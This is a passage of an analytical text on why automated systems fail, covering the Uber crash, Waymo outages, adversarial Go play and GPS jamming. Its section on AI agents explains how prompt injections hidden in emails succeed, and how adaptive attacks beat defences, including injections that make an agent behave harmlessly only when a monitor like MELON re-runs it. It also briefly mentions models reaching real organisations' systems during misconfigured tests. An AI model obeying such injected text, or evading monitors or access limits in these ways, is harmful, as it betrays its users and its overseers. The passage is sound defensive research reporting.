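The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then gave most objects a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, and combined each goal with the object's earlier positions. But according to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The woman was not near a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

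| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
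| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the software changed the woman's classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds, it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, but it hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

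The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking force built up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was more than twice that distance from the woman when it first detected her, but only about 23 metres away when it predicted her path correctly.

The crash had causes besides the gap in the design. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators. The software could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

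Drivers know that people sometimes cross roads outside crosswalks. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known situation that Uber had not made safe. More test driving can reveal unknown situations, but Uber could have learned about this one from any experienced driver.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

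### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, an Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis in the city, had prepared for dark lights. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If a car is uncertain, it sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

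For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 pm, however, they began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which matches Waymo's percentage. According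 to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

A small increase in requests can cause long delays if requests then arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

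Waymo's designers had considered that a car might meet dark traffic lights, but the company had not provided for so many cars meeting them at once. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. Once the fleet was large, the checks helped to block streets. A log of events would have given no warning, because dark traffic lights already appeared in it many times.

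Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests and can mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. This should shorten the queue of requests, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a person checking the decision.

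### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Floodwater from a creek in San Antonio swept the car away, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

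Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it barred the cars from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely.

A month later, during a storm in Atlanta, an empty car got stuck on a flooded road and Waymo suspended its service there, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said that roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses these alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for dangerous weather, so its new limit depended partly on a warning that came too late.

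In November 2026 Waymo announced two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already banned the cars from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

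Human drivers are as familiar with roadworks and police officers directing traffic as they are with jaywalking. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The recalls show that a system with extensive driving experience can still mishandle common situations, though they do not show whether robotaxis crash more often than people do.

### Distribution shift

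Uber's engineers could find and change the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. Much of the software in newer machines is a model that learned its behaviour from examples, so it has no such rule for engineers to find.

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the correct answers for the training data. It does little to determine the outputs for very different inputs. Suppose the drone's landing software learned to recognise lawns from photographs taken in summer. If every lawn in them was green, the software may rely on the colour and fail to recognise a lawn under snow. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. The right answer can also change while the input stays the same, for example when a new law changes the meaning of a road sign.

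Even a small change in the data can make a model less accurate. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition models. They followed the original procedure for choosing photographs as closely as they could, but the models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that did best on the old test generally also did best on the new one, so the old scores were still useful for comparing models, even though they understated how often each model would be wrong on new photographs.

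### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a machine could detect that an input was unlike its training data, it could slow down, stop or signal for help. The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. An image-recognition model gives each category a probability, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest one is below a threshold. However, a model trained only on cats and dogs has to divide 100 per cent between those two categories even when the picture shows a drone, and it may give 99 per cent to "cat". Other detectors compare the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the training images, and raise an alarm if none of them produced similar activity.

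Researchers often measure a detector by the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, the best detectors for a standard ImageNet model scored around 95 per cent on pictures very unlike the training data. On pictures that resembled the training data, such as animals from species the model had not learned, they scored around 80 per cent. Newer detectors may do better, and these tests used still photographs, so the scores are only a rough guide to how a detector would perform in a car.

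Most of a detector's alarms are likely to be false, like most warnings about vulnerable files, because unfamiliar inputs are also rare. If 40 inputs in 10,000 are of a new type, a detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise 32 correct alarms and 498 false ones. If every alarm stops the car, it will often stop for no reason. Uber delayed the brakes to avoid a similar problem. Sending every alarm to a remote worker instead would require enough staff for the busiest hour.

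Testers can also measure a detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of or collected, so a good score is weaker evidence about inputs nobody has imagined. A detector that examines one input at a time would have missed the problem in San Francisco, where each dark traffic light looked like any other dark traffic light.

### Doyle's catch

A successful demonstration can hide all these problems. The control engineer John Doyle warned that simulation and rapid prototyping have become so good that developers can demonstrate almost any ability under ideal enough conditions, but that making it work reliably outside those conditions is a separate and usually much harder task. The safety researcher David Woods named this warning "Doyle's catch" in 2016.

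If 0.4 per cent of events are of a new type, as the Good-Turing figures suggest, a demonstration with 100 fairly chosen events has a 67 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers who choose an easy route or a sunny day make it even less likely that a new type will appear. A fleet with 10,000 events a day will meet about 40 events of a new type daily.

Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash has the same limitation. It used the woman's recorded positions, so it showed that the new software could handle a crash its engineers had already studied in detail, but not how it would handle the next unexpected situation. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car. A year later it was still limiting the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour.

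### Whether more capable models would help

Developers can reply that these failures come from narrow software, and that a model with broad knowledge of the world would encounter fewer situations it could not interpret. Such a model might have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle as a person wherever she crossed the road.

Good evidence for this reply comes from image recognition. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On the standard ImageNet test it scored 76.2 per cent, the same as an older type of network trained on ImageNet itself. CLIP did far better than the older network when the pictures differed from those in ImageNet. It scored 72.3 per cent against 32.6 per cent on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, and 60.2 per cent against 25.2 per cent on sketches.

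A 2022 study by Alex Fang and colleagues attributed most of CLIP's advantage to the diversity of its training data. If so, CLIP did better partly because its data included more kinds of picture, and it could still do badly on kinds the data left out. Such diverse data would still help a car or drone a great deal, since many of the situations that Uber's and Waymo's vehicles handled badly are common enough to appear in it often.

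Better recognition would not have prevented all the failures. The car in San Antonio detected the water and drove on. It might have stopped if its model had been able to predict what deep water does to a car. In San Francisco the cars recognised that the traffic lights were dark, but the remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. More capable cars would have made fewer requests, though Waymo would still have needed enough staff to handle the rest.

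Wider use can also cancel out the gain, as it can for a drone that copes with high winds. If a better model made such failures a tenth as likely on each trip and Waymo then ran ten times as many trips, the total number of failures would stay the same, although each passenger would be safer.

The operating conditions of general-purpose models are hard even to define. A self-driving car can stay within a mapped area, but a language model accepts almost any text, and its developers often connect it to other software. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The misconfiguration was more serious because these models were among the most capable available.

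Developers could measure how much a more capable model helps by giving it and an older model the same situations, all recorded after both had been trained. They would need to score each model's whole response as well as whether it recognized the situation, because a car can correctly identify a flood and still drive into it.

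## Opponents who search for inputs that make a system fail

Floods and power cuts happen regardless of a machine's weaknesses, but an opponent can look for the situation that the machine handles worst and cause it repeatedly.

### Average case and worst case

Ordinary reliability is an average. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* turns up in normal use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The ordinary failure rate is the sum, over all inputs, of

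*p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Under attack, the probabilities no longer matter. What counts is

the maximum of *f*(*x*) for *x* in *A*

where *A* is the set of inputs that the opponent can both find and present. The maximum is 1 as soon as *A* contains a single input that makes the system fail, however rare that input is in normal use.

Suppose the delivery drone crashes on one landing in a million, when its camera sees a certain pattern on the ground. The chance that 100,000 random test landings reveal the fault is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, so testing will probably miss it. A fleet making 1,000 landings a day would crash this way about once every three years. But a thief who discovers the pattern can paint it on a bedsheet and bring down a drone every time he spreads it on his lawn.

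Researchers have made physical objects that image-recognition software misclassifies. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes a model turtle with markings that made such software classify it as a rifle.

Fixing most of a system's flaws also does less to stop an attacker than to prevent ordinary failures. If 20 equally rare patterns crash the drone and engineers fix 19 of them, the ordinary failure rate falls by 95 per cent, but a thief who knows the twentieth pattern still succeeds every time.

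Most real opponents are less successful than this thief, and most flights never meet one. If a fraction *q* of flights meets an opponent who succeeds with probability *s*, and the ordinary failure rate is *a*, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qs*

If *a* is one in a million, *q* is one in a thousand and *s* is 50 per cent, the overall failure rate is about 0.05 per cent. That is 500 times the ordinary rate, even though 99.9 per cent of flights meet no opponent. The concern about adversaries therefore depends on whether *s* is much larger than *a*. Researchers, soldiers and airlines have measured this, with varying precision, for attacks on signals, on predictable behaviour and on the text that AI agents read.

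### False and blocked signals

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by measuring how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false delay of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are extremely weak when they reach a receiver. A 10-watt transmitter 10 kilometres from the receiver, with nothing in between, produces a signal about 80,000 times as strong. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with noise. A spoofer imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. Civilian signals are fairly easy to imitate because their format is public. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them hard to imitate, but a strong enough jammer can still block them.

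The best-known measurements from combat are for Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer to its target. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told the US Congress in March 2024 that 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, only 6 per cent did, so Ukraine needed about 17 shells for each hit instead of one or two. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments put the success rate below 10 per cent and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell.

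Neither side has published the underlying data. Other problems, such as worn gun barrels or wrong target coordinates, may have caused some misses. But they would have affected the early shells too, so they can hardly explain a fall of this size within weeks.

The same interference also affects airliners that are not its targets. The International Air Transport Association found that incidents in which aircraft lost GPS signals rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025. Reports may have risen faster than the interference itself if crews became more likely to report it.

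These incidents have rarely endangered passengers directly, because airliners have other ways to navigate. But the usual approach to the airport in Tartu, Estonia, depended on GPS, so Finnair suspended its flights there for about a month in spring 2024. Flights resumed once pilots could use an approach that did not need GPS. Spoofing can also set off false warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and a crew that has heard many false warnings may be slower to respond to a real one.

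Attackers who get into a machine's software can also falsify its internal measurements. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes experiments on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk to a goal. With no defence in place, attacks disrupted the mission in 30 of 40 runs, some by feeding the robot false motion-sensor readings until it fell over. The runs without an attack did not reveal this weakness, because the robot succeeded in all 8 of them.

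### Exploiting predictable play in Go

An opponent can also defeat a machine without falsifying anything, if the machine's behaviour is predictable. The most thorough study of this concerns Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Computers have played Go better than any human since about 2017, but opponents have still found ways to beat them, so strong average performance does not protect a machine against its worst case.

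Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play well in general. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

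Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

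Go programs improve when they examine more positions before each move. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The adversary won by finding positions that KataGo misjudges, not by becoming a better Go player, and it loses to human amateurs.

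People can learn this strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but nobody is known to have exploited this weakness before the study. Their games had in effect tested the program for years on ordinary inputs, because people who play Go to win or learn have little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

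KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The third was a new program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type had caused the weakness.

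| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Win rate of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | 56% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move; 91% with a different trick, at 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Lost only a few per cent of games | 81% at 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096 |
| Different type of network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary | 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

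Each defence worked against existing attacks but failed against an opponent who could train again. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who has seen one such game easily recognises the others, but KataGo apparently learned to avoid particular rings without learning what they had in common.

The 4 per cent figure is as important as the higher ones. After nine rounds of training, that adversary's progress levelled off when KataGo searched deeply. A separate adversary, trained for longer, still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 positions per move, so the defended program could be beaten, but beating it took considerably more computation than before.

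### Instructions hidden in what AI agents read

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email, run code or make purchases. The model receives the user's request as text, and it receives the web pages or messages it reads during the task in the same form. Developers train models to obey the user and treat the rest as information, but no physical barrier separates the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page or message, hoping the agent will follow them.

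Gray Swan, a security company, used a large public competition, sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, to measure how often this works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for a list of urgent emails, and a marketing message in the inbox contained instructions to mark a note about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

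About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Even a success rate of half a per cent matters, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts against the most resistant model, and after 8 against the least resistant. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios were easier than others and a few skilled participants had a large share of the successes. But successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants had not begun to run out of attacks.

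Developers' own tests also show that attacks are more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a document called a system card. When the model operated a computer through its screen and mouse, fewer than one in five attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, more than half succeeded, even with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. In a restricted coding environment, none did. The model's vulnerability therefore depended on what it could read and do.

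Newer models resist known attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model from the company Reflection.

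Kurakin and his colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant developers had solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's pulse and blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. These actions were mostly harmless, so to pass the test a model had to ignore instructions from anyone but the user, rather than just recognise dangerous ones.

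Kurakin and colleagues used a group of AI agents as the attacker. Each agent wrote an injection, a set of hidden instructions for the target model, and revised it after seeing how the model responded. The agents worked in teams, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. They could reliably make even models that had done well in public tests follow the hidden instructions. Every target became less resistant as the attacking models became more capable.

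This does not mean that an ordinary email will hijack a Gemini product, because the researchers switched off the protections that Google adds around the model, and a model that logs a harmless measurement might still refuse to send somebody's passwords to a stranger. But if stronger models also make stronger attackers, a model with a low score today could score higher when attacked by later models.

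### Why defences pass fixed tests and then fail

Developers often test a defence against attacks that worked on earlier systems, and they may use some of the same attacks to build it. An opponent has no reason to use only those attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tried to break 12 published defences for language models. Some defences aimed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90 per cent for most of them.

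The automated attacks repeat a short cycle. A program proposes many versions of an attack, scores how close each comes to succeeding, keeps the best ones and varies them. This works whenever the attacker receives some feedback. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. About 1 per cent of the attacks on the standard list succeeded against this defence, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The adapted attacks often presented the harmful action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the request did not counter this tactic.

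Another defence, called MELON, runs the agent twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent still takes the same actions, the text it read must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. Attacks by a program that had no information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the program a description of the defence, it found injections instructing the agent to behave harmlessly if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

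The simulated robot's attackers adapted in a similar way. After the defender learned to reject sudden changes in sensor readings, an attacker introduced an error small enough to stay below the alarm threshold and let it build up. The defended robot completed only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had worked before. It also completed only 14 of 30 other runs in which the attack had failed against the undefended robot, so some of the defences may have interfered with the robot's own control.

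Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They had plenty of computing power, and for some defences they could see the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. Their results show that the defences can be beaten, but not how often criminals will beat them. They still consider detectors worth using, because detectors stop careless attackers.

Their argument also implies a limit on what any test can prove. When testers fail to break a defence, they learn only that their own attacks did not work. A thousand flights without an accident are evidence about the next thousand if the weather stays similar, but a thousand failed attacks provide little evidence about an attack that works differently.

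### What each side hides before a war

A developer can at least invite people to attack a chatbot before its release, but a military cannot test a new missile against its enemy before using it.

The enemy also has good reason to hide what it would do. Using a jammer reveals its frequencies and methods, which lets the other side prepare. Armed forces therefore reserve some settings of their radars, radios and jammers for wartime, which the US military calls "war reserve modes". Exercises and intelligence reports show how an opponent behaves in peacetime, which is a biased sample of how it will behave in war. The Good-Turing method therefore cannot estimate from them how often surprises will come once fighting starts.

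The Excalibur shell built up a good record in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces fired it from 2007 against opponents with little ability to jam it. That record was accurate for those wars, but it could not be used to predict how the shell would perform against Russian jammers.

Fighting exposes the hidden methods, but both sides then change them. Suppose each version of a weapon works for six weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and its maker needs six months to produce the next version. The weapon then works about a quarter of the time. Cutting the update time to two months would raise that to roughly two-thirds, without making the weapon any harder to jam. In Ukraine, both armies responded to jamming with drones that receive their commands through a long optical fibre. The fibre is immune to radio jamming but limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

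In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) note that countries may keep their systems' capabilities secret even from allies. Allies would then have to operate near machines whose behaviour they can't predict. They also conclude that no reliability programme can fully guarantee how such weapons will perform in operations.

An opponent can make information less useful without doing anything. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Soviet officers could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched an attack. But as Scharre points out, they would have learned nothing from a denial, because an American government that had attacked would also have denied it. By contrast, nuclear power plant operators who see a strange reading can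 telephone the manufacturer and believe the answer.

### Training, testing, sensors and permissions

Designers have several replies to all this, and they work to different degrees.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, reliably stops those attacks. In Go, it also increased the computing power needed to find new ones. The method is limited by the supply of attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues spent 18 times as much computing power on finding attacks as on training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but nobody has yet shown this.

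Red-teaming means asking people or programs to attack a system before real opponents do. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search broke 69 per cent of a set of defended scenarios, while the participants in a human competition together broke all of them. A year later, a study using different tests found that human attacks had almost stopped working on the newest models, but a swarm of AI agents still succeeded. These results suggest that a red team has to be at least as capable as the opponents it stands in for, and that its findings go out of date. Because the tests differed, the two studies do not prove that machines have overtaken people as attackers.

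Using different kinds of sensors helps because an opponent must then deceive several at once. A drone can check its satellite position against an inertial unit, which measures the drone's acceleration without external signals that an opponent could jam. But inertial units drift. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

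Because of this drift, the drone has to tolerate some disagreement between the two speeds. If it raises an alarm only when they differ by more than half a metre per second, a spoofer can shift its apparent position by 0.4 metres per second and lead it 240 metres astray in ten minutes. The check still prevents the spoofer from sending the drone to another town in an instant. Adding a camera that recognises landmarks would make the attack harder still.

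Designers can also narrow a model's permissions to limit what it can do if an opponent deceives it. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

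An injection can still make the second model produce a false summary, but it cannot add a new action to the plan. The system's structure guarantees this whether or not the model recognises an attack, so a better-worded attack does not weaken the guarantee. The protection makes the system somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard set, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

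Owners can also keep a machine away from opponents, which reduces *q* in the formula for the overall failure rate. Eckersley advised armed forces in 2018 to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could influence the input, and to use it first for tasks such as logistics and repairs. For software security, Ghanem gives five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do without approval: its exposure to adversaries, the consequences of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse the mistake, how urgent the action is, and how easily someone can check it. By these criteria, an agent that reads strangers' emails should have less freedom than one that reads only its owner's files, even if both use the same model.

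Armed forces can follow Eckersley's advice only in part, because an enemy has some influence over everything that a weapon's sensors detect.

### What attacks cost, and whether people do better

Finding inputs that make a system fail can be difficult. Training the adversary that beat KataGo required access to a copy of the program and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train it, equivalent to about six years on a single GPU. The adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs that it had not practised on. Keeping a system private and varying its design therefore gives its owner some protection, although human players who understood the adversary's strategy used it against several other programs.

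Participants in the prompt injection competition could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually have to discover this information first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not as a forecast of real attacks. An attacker who sends 139 suspicious emails to one company may also be noticed before any of them works.

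Jamming has military drawbacks. A jammer's signal reveals its location, which makes it a target, and can interfere with its owner's navigation too. Forces that jam continuously also give the enemy's engineers plenty of signals to study.

People can also be fooled, which matters when comparing them with machines. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy tanks, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. Scharre argues that people still have some natural resistance to manipulation, because a soldier who hears an order to attack his own side can dismiss it as a ruse, while a machine may carry it out. The Go results partly support him, since even amateurs do not fall for the ring.

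People also fall for attacks much like prompt injection. In a common fraud, an employee receives an email that appears to come from a manager or supplier and asks for a payment to a new account. The FBI recorded losses of about $2.8 billion from such schemes in 2024. Companies train staff to spot these messages, with mixed results. A more dependable protection is to require a second person to confirm any large payment by calling a number already on file. This can stop the payment even when the first employee believes the email.

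## Failures that combine or strike many systems at once

Having a second employee confirm a payment is effective because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same email. Much of safety engineering relies on similar reasoning. If a pump and its alarm each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one day in 10,000. Joint failures can be more frequent when the two share a cause, as when duplicate computers run on one faulty power supply, or when one failure helps cause the other.

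### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that dangerous combinations of failures are unavoidable in some systems, however well people run them.

Perrow starts with the way parts affect one another. On an assembly line, each station mainly affects the next, so a worker who sees a jam knows where to look. In a nuclear plant, one pipe may serve several purposes, and parts with unrelated jobs may sit side by side or share a power supply. A leak can then disable a device that no engineer expected it to affect. He calls such interactions complex and expects some to surprise designers and confuse operators.

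Engineers cannot examine every combination in advance. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible sets of three failures, and reviewing them at one a minute would take 316 years. If each part is out of order a thousandth of the time, independently of the others, any given three are all out of order only a billionth of the time. But there are so many sets that at least three parts are out of order about 8 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these sets are harmless. If one in a million is dangerous, the plant has about 166 dangerous sets that nobody has listed.

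A surprise need not end in disaster if people have time to work out what has happened. In a tightly coupled system they do not, because one event triggers the next too fast or too directly for anyone to intervene. Perrow sorted industries by both properties:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

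Charles Perrow concluded that systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways will sometimes have accidents that no designer could have prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow also argued that the obvious remedies would not work. Extra safety devices add parts, which can interact in new ways. Better management has to meet conflicting demands, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system surprises them, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow rehearsed procedures immediately. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, dispute this argument about management. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he considered even rare accidents with them intolerable.

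The argument does not show how often such accidents will happen. Scharre, who accepts the argument, writes that they are inevitable over a long enough period, but so is anything with a constant chance of happening. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of happening within a century. Scharre also grants that nobody can predict the rate accurately for complex systems.

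### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer remove heat from the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

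A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The operators had no instrument for the water level around the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising its level while the reactor was losing water. Fearing that the system would fill completely, the operators cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core overheated and partly melted.

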